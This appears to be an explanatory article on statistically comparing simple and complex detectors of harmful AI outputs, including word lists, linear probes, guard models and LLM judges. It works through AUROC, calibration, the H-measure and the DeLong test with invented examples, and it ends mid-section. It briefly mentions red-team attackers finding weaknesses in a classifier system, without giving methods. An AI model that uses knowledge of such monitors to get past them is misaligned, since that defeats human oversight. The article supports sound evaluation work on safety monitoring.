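# Statistical comparison of simple and complex detectors of harmful AI outputs

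## What is being compared when a simple detector is set against a complex one?

A detector of harmful AI outputs gives each output of an AI system a score, and a higher score means the output is more likely to be harmful. The output may be text, such as an answer in a chat, or an action, such as a command that an AI agent runs on a computer. The test set's labelling rule defines "harmful", so the same text can be labelled harmful in one test set and harmless in another. Companies run detectors alongside their AI systems and block, log or review high-scoring outputs.

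Detectors range from lists of words to language models with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The large models usually cost more, take longer and are harder to check, so a developer wants to know whether they catch enough additional harmful outputs to be worth using. To find out, the developer runs both kinds of detector on labelled outputs and compares their scores with the labels. Any test set is a sample, so part of the measured difference between two detectors will be due to chance, and most of the statistics in such a comparison estimate how much.

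### From word lists to LLM judges

A word list is the simplest detector in common use. A program searches a text for each entry, and the score can be a yes or no, a count of matches or a sum of weights. Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe a list of about 20,000 terms that screens students' questions to an educational chatbot. They rank the terms by an odds ratio, which is the odds that a harmful text contains the term divided by the odds that a harmless text does. They add 1 to every count to avoid division by zero. A term that occurs in 40 of 1,000 harmful texts and in 4 of 1,000 harmless ones would have an odds ratio of (41/961) ÷ (5/997), or about 8.5. The top-ranked terms block a question at once, while the rest are used only after a small neural network has assessed the context.

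Running such a list takes very little compute, and the matched term fully explains each flag. But the list handles context poorly. If it contains "kill", it will flag a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Building the list can also require a more complex system than running it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a language model with 70 billion parameters to pick the 6,178 terms in its list, which filters biological-risk material out of training documents.

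Logistic regression on word counts first turns each text into a row of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is usually the word's TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which is its count in the text multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 texts, a word that occurs in 9,900 of them has a multiplier of 0.01 and a word that occurs in 10 has a multiplier of 6.9, so common words count for almost nothing. The regression multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds the products and a constant to get a sum s, and converts s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The method runs easily on an ordinary processor, and a person can list the words that raised a given score. It ignores word order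 unless the developer also counts short phrases.

A linear probe is the same regression with different inputs. As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations, and the probe uses these instead of word counts. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write the score as s = w₀ + zᵀw, where z is the average of the activations over the text, w holds one weight for each activation and w₀ is a constant. On a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a probe of one layer has 4,097 parameters. The developer needs access to the model's internals, but the probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token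 (a word or piece of a word). A separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A guard model's score comes from a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. These models vary widely in size. *GLiGuard* (2026) compares a guard with 0.3 billion parameters to others with 7 to 27 billion. Guard models answer in words, so getting a probability takes an extra step. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes this step. The model assigns a raw score to every possible next token. The method keeps only the scores for "unsafe" (u) and "safe" (v) and calculates the probability of harm as e^u/(e^u + e^v). If u = 2.0 and v = 0.5, the probability is 0.82. The reason for a score is hard to inspect because it is spread across billions of parameters.

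An LLM judge is a general language model that works from a written instruction, with no special training for the task. It can return a label, a rating or a mark on a rubric. The judge that Fei and colleagues use to grade answers to harmful questions records whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if it is, 0 if not) and rates how convincing (c) and how specific (d) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is (1 − r) × (c + d − 2)/8, so a non-refusal with ratings of 4 and 3 gets 0.625. The score lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability. A judge is often the most expensive detector to run. It can write out a reason for its verdict, but that reason may not be what produced the score.

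The judge's performance is not necessarily an upper limit for lighter detectors. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treated it as one for each model studied, but the paper's lighter method scored slightly higher than the judge on some models.

### Simple detectors and transparent ones

A detector is simple if it has few parts. It is also transparent if a person can read off the reasons for a score. Word lists and regressions on word counts are transparent at least for one output at a time, because a person can read the two entries that matched even when the full list of 20,000 is too long to read. A linear probe has fewer parameters than many word lists, but a single activation and its weight usually have no plain meaning.

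Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran a series of experiments to find out what probes rely on. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers on a model's activations, to separate malicious from benign prompts. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They then had a language model rewrite the malicious prompts to remove the harm but keep the wording, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. The share fell to 17% or less after a second rewrite also changed the phrasing, on the two datasets where they report this step. Much of the probes' apparent skill at detecting harm came from recognizing a style of request, and the researchers could not have learned this from the weights alone.

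The type of small detector matters to anyone who prefers one because it is auditable. A school that has to explain why it blocked a message can point to the term that a keyword filter matched. A probe also takes little compute, but it gives the school little to explain the decision with.

Probes add much less delay than guard models. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives 50 to 90 milliseconds per text for guard models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, against about 4 for a probe that shares the main model's computation. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, cite a range of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for guard models and report under 1 for their own probe (a six-layer network, so not a linear one). Developers also combine simple and complex detectors. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on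 live traffic, a linear probe checked every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a guard model. The guard of the Polish model family *PLLuM* (2025) uses a keyword filter alongside trained classifiers. In such a system, the comparison is about whether the second detector adds anything to the first.

These savings matter little if the simple detector misses harmful outputs. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out that the number of tolerable misses depends on the product: a consumer chat service may accept a few to avoid annoying its users, while a clinical tool may not.

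### Prompts and outputs

Much of the published evidence concerns prompts rather than outputs. Detecting harmful prompts is a different task from detecting harmful outputs, because a harmful prompt may get a refusal, which is benign, and an innocent-looking prompt may get a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues, Oldfield and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all tested detectors on prompts. Artificial Analysis scored 7,232 prompts and no responses in a comparison done in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guard models compared. Such results are indirect, and sometimes weak, evidence about outputs.

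A detector of harmful outputs may read other text besides the output. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system that judged prompts and responses separately with one that read each response together with its prompt. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the first system and 2 in 226,000 on the second. The second system's rate was about half the first's, but it rests on only two discoveries, and the systems were protecting different models. To compare a simple detector with a complex one fairly, researchers should at least state which text each one received.

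### Labels, thresholds and prevalence

To act on a score, a developer picks a threshold and flags everything at or above it. A developer can also use more than one threshold. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the detector blocks a prompt with a harm probability of 0.9 or more and lets one below 0.3 straight through. For anything in between, it checks the model's answer before release.

Once a threshold is fixed, every output in a labelled test set falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented detector, A, on 1,000 outputs:

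| | Label: harmful | Label: benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 45 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 855 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 |

The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of harmful outputs that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign outputs that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lower it, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold. Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are harmful, here 10%.

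Prevalence is often far higher in a test set than in use. Suppose that in use one output in 1,000 is harmful, and that TPR and FPR stay the same. Out of 100,000 outputs, the detector then flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 benign ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls from 64% in the test set to 1.6%. Many published comparisons report the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). It falls from 0.71 to 0.03 although the detector has not changed. F1 scores from test sets with different prevalence are therefore not comparable. Among the sets that Artificial Analysis used, about 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic and 44% of XSTest prompts are unsafe.

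### Test data and the paired design

Developers divide labelled data into training, validation and test sets. The detector learns its weights from the training set, developers choose settings such as the threshold on the validation set, and they keep the test set for the final measurement. Khatri and colleagues split one dataset 80/10/10. Fei and colleagues tried 100 values for each of two thresholds on validation data, kept the pair with the best F1 and held back 1,000 other examples for testing. Tuning a setting on the test set makes the result look better than it is. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weight for their combinations of detectors on the test set. In their main case, this probably inflated the result only slightly, since they report that an equal mix did almost as well.

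In a paired design, which Artificial Analysis used with its prompts, both detectors score the same outputs. A hard test set is then equally hard for both, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. For example, suppose detector A from the table is compared with an invented detector, B, which also has an FPR of 5%. A catches 80 of the 100 harmful outputs and B catches 88. Both detectors catch 79 of the harmful outputs, A alone catches 1, B alone catches 9, and both miss 11.

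The standard error of a figure is the typical amount it would vary across new test sets of the same size. For A's TPR it is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 72% to 88% for A; such intervals contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The difference between A and B is 8 points. If each detector had been tested on its own set of 100 harmful outputs, the standard error of that difference would be 5.2 points and the interval would run from −2 to 18, which includes zero. With pairing, the standard error is 3.1 points and the interval runs from 2 to 14.

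A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two detectors were equally good. In the paired example, it depends only on the 10 disagreements. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1, in either direction, would be 22/1,024, so p = 0.021. This is not the probability that the detectors are equally good. Researchers commonly call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. The type I error rate is how often a test reports a difference when there is none, and for a valid test with this cut-off it is at most about 5%.

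### Discrimination and calibration

The comparison covers two properties of the detectors' scores, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank harmful outputs above benign ones, and is usually summarized by the AUROC. Calibration is how closely a detector's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a detector is well calibrated, about 30% of the outputs it scores around 0.3 are harmful. Counting the harmful outputs caught at one threshold uses only part of the information in the scores.

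A detector can rank outputs well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Dividing every score by ten doesn't change the ranking, but it ruins good calibration, because an output that scored 0.8 now scores 0.08. A detector that gives every output in the table's test set a score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated there, because 10% of the outputs are harmful, but it is useless for picking them out. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in a real detector, the guard model WildGuard. On prompts built to evade safeguards, it had an F1 score of 92.8%, but its confidence and its accuracy differed by 34.9 percentage points on average.

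A count of matched words is not a probability, and neither is the judge's score of 0.625. A developer has to fit a conversion from these scores to probabilities on validation data before comparing their calibration with a probe's. The same kind of conversion can often fix a badly calibrated guard model, but it cannot fix poor discrimination, which depends on the order of the outputs, because it keeps higher scores higher.

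## What does AUROC measure, and what does it leave out?

AUROC, often shortened to AUC, stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows every combination of TPR and FPR that a detector can reach. The area under it is a single number, so researchers can compare two detectors without first agreeing on a threshold.

Here are the scores of a simple and a complex detector on nine invented outputs, four harmful (h1 to h4) and five benign (b1 to b5):

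| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | b5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Complex** | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

### From thresholds to an area

The ROC curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls. When the threshold is above every score, the detector flags nothing and both rates are 0. Each harmful output the threshold then passes adds 1/4 to the TPR, and each benign one adds 1/5 to the FPR. For the simple detector, the threshold passes, in order, h1 (TPR 25%), b1 (FPR 20%), h2 and h3 (TPR 75%), b2 and b3 (FPR 60%), h4 (TPR 100%), and b4 and b5 (FPR 100%). These steps form a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up and then along the top, while random scores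 give, on average, the diagonal.

The area under the staircase consists of five columns, one for each benign output, each 1/5 wide. The height of a column is the share of harmful outputs that score above that benign output. For the simple detector, the heights are 25% for b1, 75% for b2 and b3, and 100% for b4 and b5. They average 75%, so the AUROC is 0.75. For the complex detector, the height is 75% for b1 and 100% for the rest, so the AUROC is 0.95.

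The columns amount to a count of pairs. With m harmful outputs and n benign ones,

AUROC = (1/mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ k(hᵢ, bⱼ),

where k is 1 if the harmful output has the higher score, 1/2 if the scores are equal and 0 if the benign output has the higher score. In the simple detector's case, h1 outscores five benign outputs, h2 and h3 outscore four each and h4 outscores two, so 15 of the 20 pairs are in the right order. The complex detector gets 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 19. Statisticians know this count as the Mann–Whitney statistic and use it to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

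AUROC therefore estimates the probability that a random harmful output scores above a random benign one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 0 for a detector that scores every benign output above every harmful one. AUROC is also the average TPR when every FPR from 0 to 100% counts equally (Hand, 2009, *Measuring classifier performance*). Nine outputs are too few to show that the complex detector is better. The next section uses the DeLong test to assess how much of such a difference could be due to chance.

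### Changes that leave AUROC the same

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer squares all the simple detector's scores, h1 drops from 0.9 to 0.81 and h4 from 0.3 to 0.09, but the AUROC stays at 0.75. This makes it easy to compare a detector that outputs a word count with one that outputs a probability. But AUROC doesn't measure calibration or show whether one threshold will work everywhere. Suppose a detector's scores are all 0.3 higher on long answers than on short ones. Its AUROC may be excellent on each kind of answer, yet a threshold that suits the short answers will flag far too many long ones. In *Beyond Easy Wins*, Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025) criticize AUROC for this in tests of detectors of AI-written text, and they add a penalty for detectors whose FPR varies from one setting to another.

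AUROC also does not depend on prevalence, unlike precision. If the test set contained ten copies of each benign output, the simple detector would order 150 of 200 pairs correctly, and its AUROC would still be 0.75.

That holds only if the additional benign outputs resemble the old ones. Suppose a researcher instead adds 95 harmless answers about the weather, and both detectors score them all at 0. The simple detector still has 5 pairs in the wrong order and the complex one still has 1, but there are now 400 pairs. The AUROCs rise to 0.988 and 0.998, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.01, even though neither detector has become better at separating the outputs that were hard to tell apart. A small gap between two high AUROCs may therefore be due more to easy benign outputs than to similarity between the detectors.

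AUROC doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the simple detector's best threshold is 0.6, which gives one miss and one false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.3, which gives three false alarms and no misses. The AUROC is 0.75 in both cases.

### Equal areas under different curves

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and be useful for different jobs. Two more invented detectors, C and D, both have an AUROC of 0.75. C gives half of the harmful outputs higher scores than all other outputs but cannot distinguish the other half from benign outputs. Its curve rises straight to a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 0, then runs in a straight line to the top right corner. D gives half of the benign outputs lower scores than all other outputs but cannot distinguish the other half from harmful ones. Its curve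 runs in a straight line to a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 50%, then along the top.

| FPR | TPR of C | TPR of D |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 55% | 20% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% |

The curves cross at an FPR of one third. A company that blocks outputs automatically would want C, because it can tolerate few false alarms. D would suit a first filter that clears half of the harmless traffic before a slower detector checks the rest.

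Half of the weight in AUROC falls on FPRs above 50%, where a detector flags most benign outputs and few developers would use it. Ayoobi and colleagues propose an average that gives more weight to low FPRs, halving the weight for every 5-percentage-point increase in FPR. On that measure, C would get 0.54 and D 0.14. The choice of halving rate is a judgement about the application, and a different rate would give different scores.

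### Yes/no verdicts and coarse scores

Some detectors, especially LLM judges, return only "harmful" or "harmless". All flagged outputs then tie, and so do all unflagged ones. The ROC curve therefore has a single point between its two corners, joined to each by a straight line. The area under the curve is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, which is the average of the TPR and the share of benign outputs that the detector does not flag.

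If the complex detector in the nine-output example returned only a verdict, with a threshold of 0.7, it would flag just h1, h2 and h3, and its AUROC would fall from 0.95 to 0.875. The underlying judgement is the same, but h4 now ties with all five benign outputs instead of outscoring four of them. Ties can also raise AUROC. With a threshold of 0.6, the simple detector's verdicts have an AUROC of 0.775, slightly above the 0.75 of its graded scores, because some pairs that the scores put in the wrong order become ties.

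This matters when a judge that gives verdicts is compared with a probe that gives graded scores. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, so its AUROC is 0.875. The probe has the same rates at one threshold, and at a lower one it has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%. Even with only straight lines between these points, its AUROC is 0.93. The probe therefore appears better, but at an FPR of 5% both detectors catch the same share of harmful outputs. The probe's additional thresholds help only a developer who might use them. A fairer comparison would set the probe's threshold to match the judge's FPR and compare the TPRs, or derive a graded score from the probabilities that the judge assigns to its possible answers.

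Scores with only a few levels cause a milder version of the problem. The rubric-based judge described earlier, which combines a refusal check with two ratings from 1 to 5, can produce only nine different scores. Suppose the two detectors in the nine-output example reported only "high" (0.75 or more), "medium" (0.35 to 0.75) or "low". The complex detector would keep its AUROC of 0.95, but the simple one would drop from 0.75 to 0.575, nearly doubling the gap between them.

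AUROC also changes in noticeable steps when there are few outputs. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, used an LLM judge with five severity levels to score test runs of language models. For each of three model sizes, they compared 10 runs of a safety-trained model with 10 runs of a version without its refusal behaviour. In their main configuration, the AUROC was 1.00 for two sizes and 0.98 for the third, where one safe run had an unusually low score. Ten runs of each kind make 100 pairs, so each pair contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC, and the 0.02 shortfall is equivalent to ranking two pairs wrongly.

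Software has to handle ties properly. Hand's rule is to draw a group of tied outputs as one diagonal segment, which matches the half credit in the formula. If a program instead takes tied outputs in file order, it will report an AUROC of 1 for a useless detector that scores everything at 0.5 when the file lists the harmful outputs first.

### Hand's objection

Hand criticizes AUROC mainly because it implies different error costs for different detectors. Let c be the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, c is 1/4. A developer who knows c should flag an output when its probability of harm is above c, to minimize the total cost. A developer who doesn't know c can calculate this minimum cost for many values of c and take a weighted average. Hand proved that AUROC is equivalent to such an average.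 For a prevalence of π, the average cost per output is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC). But the weights depend on the detector's own scores, because a value of c counts for more if the detector gives many outputs a probability of harm close to it.

Detectors C and D show the effect. Suppose half of all outputs are harmful. C puts 75% of outputs into a mixed group in which one in three is harmful, so 75% of the weight falls on c = 1/3, where a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. D also puts 75% of outputs into a mixed group, but two in three are harmful, so 75% of the weight falls on c = 2/3, where a miss costs half as much as a false alarm. The two AUROCs are equal only because they rest on different assumptions about costs. If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm for both detectors, D's errors cost half as much as C's. If a false alarm costs twice as much as a miss, C's errors cost half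 as much as D's.

Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers. His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every detector. It is 1 − L/L₀, where L is the detector's average minimum loss and L₀ is the average minimum loss of a detector that cannot separate the classes. His default weights, 6c(1 − c), are greatest when the two errors are equally bad. With these weights, C and D both have an H-measure of 0.35. For cases where misses are probably worse than false alarms, he suggests weights that peak at c = 1/4, which give C an H-measure of 0.23 and D 0.45.

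AUROC and the H-measure can rank models differently on real data. Hand compared two logistic regressions fitted to a small set of bank customers, each using different facts about them. The first had an AUROC of 0.567 and an H-measure of 0.038, and the second had 0.591 and 0.035, so the second was better by AUROC but worse by H-measure. Both models were close to useless and the differences were tiny, so the example shows only that such a reversal can happen.

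In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply that Hand's result depends on developers always choosing the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic, partly because the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. They instead use the score of a randomly chosen output as the threshold and treat every value of c as equally likely. The expected cost is then again a linear function of AUROC, and the assumption about costs is the same for every detector. With equal numbers of harmful and benign outputs, the expected cost is 1/4 + (1 − AUROC)/2. Even a perfect ranking has an expected cost of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold is often a poor one.

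Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, accept the mathematics but not the assumption that every output's score is equally likely to be the threshold. Under that assumption, a developer is as likely to flag nearly everything as nearly nothing, which is implausible when one output in 1,000 is harmful. They agree that AUROC is a coherent measure of how well the scores separate the two classes, but they doubt its relevance because outputs do not arrive in pairs with one known to be harmful.

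An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure …?* (2013), argues that AUROC is coherent for screening, where staff can check only a fixed share of cases. A moderation team that can read the top 2% of outputs each day is in this position. But AUROC averages over all possible shares as if they were equally likely, and a team that knows its share can measure performance at that share instead.

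The H-measure's default weights are also arbitrary, as Hand admits. Flach and colleagues see no stronger case for them than for equal weights, and *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) also calls the H-measure's assumptions arbitrary. The default has since changed. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposed weights that are lopsided when one class is rarer, and in the 2021 version the weights peak where c equals the prevalence. If 10% of the outputs in a test set are harmful, the most weight therefore goes to a miss being nine times as costly as a false alarm. If the set is balanced, the most weight goes to equal costs. Researchers often choose a test set's prevalence for convenience, so they should set the weights themselves or at least report them.

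None of this affects which detector is better when one ROC curve is never below the other. In the nine-output example, the complex detector's TPR is at least as high as the simple one's at every FPR, so it is at least as good whatever the misclassification costs. Hand expects most real curves to cross, and cites a 1998 comparison in which one classifier had the highest curve throughout on only one of ten datasets. When curves cross, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, recommend choosing thresholds based on what the developer knows about costs and prevalence, then comparing the expected losses.

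## How does the DeLong test decide whether two AUROCs differ?

In the nine-output example, the complex detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and the simple one has 0.75, a gap of 0.20. Nine other outputs would probably have given a different gap. The DeLong test estimates how much the gap would vary between test sets, then checks whether 0.20 is large compared with that variation. Both AUROCs come from the same outputs, so their errors are correlated, which is the main complication in the test.

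### Why separate confidence intervals are not enough

As with the paired TPRs earlier, an unusually hard test set lowers both AUROCs, and these shared errors largely cancel in the difference. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two AUROCs and r is the correlation between them across test sets. In a paired design r is typically positive, according to *powerROC* (2025), which describes a tool for planning sample sizes.

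For example, take two detectors with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.93, each with a standard error of 0.015. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 0.87 to 0.93 and from 0.90 to 0.96. These intervals overlap, but the difference may still be statistically significant, depending on r. If r is 0, the standard error of the difference is 0.021 and p is 0.16, but if r is 0.8, the standard error is 0.0095 and p is 0.002. The intervals are the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from them which p-value is right.

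The effect can be large. In *Comparing Two Diagnostic Processes*, Hossain and Sumi (2013) simulated pairs of medical tests with true AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.80. Each simulation had 80 diseased and 80 healthy patients, who correspond to harmful and benign outputs. The DeLong test found a significant difference in 54% of simulations when the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.25, and in 93% when it was 0.75.

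A small difference can therefore be more statistically significant than a large one. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) used *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, to compare the raw ROC curve of a clinical score with smoothed versions of it. One smoothing method lowered the AUROC by 5.1 percentage points (p = 0.0006). Another lowered it by only 1.5 points but had a smaller p-value (p = 0.0000006), because its curve was more strongly correlated with the raw one.

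### The calculation

*Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) estimates the correlation from the test set, without assuming a particular distribution for the scores. The method gives every output a component for each detector. For a harmful output, the component is the share of benign outputs that score below it. For a benign output, it is the share of harmful outputs that score above it, which is the height of that output's column under the ROC curve. Ties count half, as before.

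The simple detector gives h2 a score of 0.7, which is above four of the five benign outputs, so the component is 0.8. The full set is:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 | b5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| **Complex** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Difference** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

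In each of the first two rows, the harmful components average to the detector's AUROC, and so do the benign ones. The differences average 0.20 in both classes. If the differences were the same for every output, the gap between the AUROCs would hardly depend on which outputs the test set contained. The more the differences vary from output to output, the less certain the gap is.

For the 4 harmful outputs, the differences' squared deviations from 0.20 add up to 0.08. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of outputs, gives a variance of 0.0267, and dividing that by 4 gives the harmful outputs' contribution to the uncertainty, 0.0067. For the 5 benign outputs, the squared deviations add up to 0.175. Dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.0438, and dividing that by 5 gives a contribution of 0.0088. The unrounded contributions add up to 0.0154, and the square root of that is the standard error,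 0.124.

The test statistic z is the gap divided by its standard error, 0.20/0.124 = 1.61. If the detectors had equal true AUROCs, z would approximately follow a standard normal distribution and would be at least 1.61 from zero about 11% of the time. So p is about 0.11, and the difference is not significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.124, or about −0.04 to 0.44, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a very large one.

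DeLong and colleagues' own formulation uses matrices, which give the same answer and also show the correlation. Each class has a matrix containing the variance of each detector's components and their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Among the harmful outputs, the variances are 0.0633 (simple) and 0.0100 (complex), and the covariance is 0.0233. Among the benign outputs, the values are 0.0938, 0.0125 and 0.0313, in the same order. Dividing each matrix by its class size and adding the two gives variances of 0.0346 and 0.0050 for the AUROCs and a covariance of 0.0121. The standard errors of the two AUROCs are therefore 0.186 and 0.071, and their correlation, r, is 0.92. If r were 0, the standard error of the difference would be 0.199 instead of 0.124, and z would be only 1.0.

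With three detectors, such as a word list, a probe and an LLM judge, the matrices have three rows and three columns. A single chi-squared test can check whether all three AUROCs are equal. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) extends the method to outcomes with more than two levels, which would suit a test set with harm grades from 0 to 4.

Now suppose 40 harmful and 50 benign outputs, all independent, show the same pattern, with each component difference occurring ten times as often. The AUROCs are still 0.75 and 0.95, but the standard error falls to 0.035 and z rises to about 5.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.13 to 0.27, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for it.

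The formula can also help a researcher choose how many harmful and benign outputs to test. *Optimal sampling ratios in comparative diagnostic trials* (2012) shows that, for a fixed total, the test is most likely to detect a difference when the ratio of harmful to benign outputs is the square root of the ratio of their variances. Here that is √(0.0267/0.0438), or 0.78. A researcher who could label 90 outputs would ideally have about 39 harmful and 51 benign. The variances are unknown before the study, so the researcher would have to estimate them from a small pilot.

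### What the test assumes

The null hypothesis is that two fixed detectors have the same true AUROC on the kind of outputs that the test set represents. "Fixed" means that the developer finished training both detectors, on other data, before testing them, a condition that Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) stress in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*. The standard error covers only chance differences in which outputs landed in the test set, not how much a probe's AUROC would change if the developer retrained it on different examples. In cross-validation, the developer trains a new version of each detector for every part of the data. When Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the DeLong test to cross-validation in simulations, it had a type I error rate of 21% (*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*).

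The outputs must also be independent. If the 90 outputs in the larger example were ten copies of the original nine, the formula would still give a z of 5.7, although the copies contain no new information.

Finally, the test needs enough outputs of both kinds for the normal approximation to work. Chen and colleagues simulated 20,000 test sets for each of several settings with equally good detectors. For uncorrelated detectors and 50 to 200 cases per class, the type I error rate was between 5.0% and 5.4%, close to the intended 5%. Across Hossain and Sumi's 12 settings with 20 cases per class and identical ROC curves, the average rate was 5.8%. The DeLong test therefore rejected slightly too often in these settings, although Hossain and Sumi describe it as a little conservative.

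The variance formula is slightly biased in small samples. In *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, Brunner and Konietschke (2024) derive an unbiased formula for a single AUROC and find that the bias of common alternatives depends on the unknown distributions of the scores. Chen and colleagues tried an unbiased formula for the difference between two AUROCs and considered the change too small to matter. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* reports a similar result for a simulated radiology study, where the chance of detecting a difference was 10.7% with the DeLong formula and 10.6% with an unbiased one.

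With nine outputs, the choice of formula matters. The unbiased standard error of the gap is 0.082 instead of 0.124, which changes p from 0.11 to 0.01. With 40 harmful and 50 benign outputs in the same pattern, the two standard errors are 0.034 and 0.035. If a result depends on which of two reasonable formulas the researcher picked, the researcher needs more data.

### A faster algorithm

The obvious way to calculate the components is to compare every harmful output with every benign one. For a test set with 5,000 harmful and 45,000 benign outputs, that takes 225 million comparisons per detector. In *Fast Implementation of DeLong's Algorithm*, Sun and Xu (2014) replaced the comparisons with ranks, which a computer can get by sorting the scores.

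Ranking the simple detector's nine scores from lowest to highest shows why this works. The harmful output h2 has rank 7, so six outputs score below it. It has rank 3 among the four harmful outputs, so two of those six are harmful. The other four are benign, which equals the difference between the two ranks, 7 − 3 = 4. Dividing by the five benign outputs gives the component of 0.8 from the table. For a benign output, the same subtraction gives the number of harmful outputs below it. The output b1 has rank 8 overall and rank 5 among benign outputs, so three of the four harmful outputs score lower and the component is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

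Tied outputs each get the average of the ranks they occupy, called a mid-rank. If h2 had the same score as b1, both would have rank 7.5, and the subtraction would give 4.5, which includes the half credit for the tie.

The program sorts the scores three times for each detector: all outputs together, the harmful ones alone and the benign ones alone. Sorting N items takes roughly N × log₂N steps, so the 50,000 outputs need about 1.5 million steps instead of 225 million, and the result is the same. *Linearithmic and unbiased implementation of DeLong's algorithm* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version that is fast and also removes the bias. Free code is available, for instance in WORC, a toolbox for medical image classification. The WORC function requires the outputs labelled 1 (here, the harmful ones) to come first in the data, and any other order gives meaningless results.

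### Other tests of the two areas

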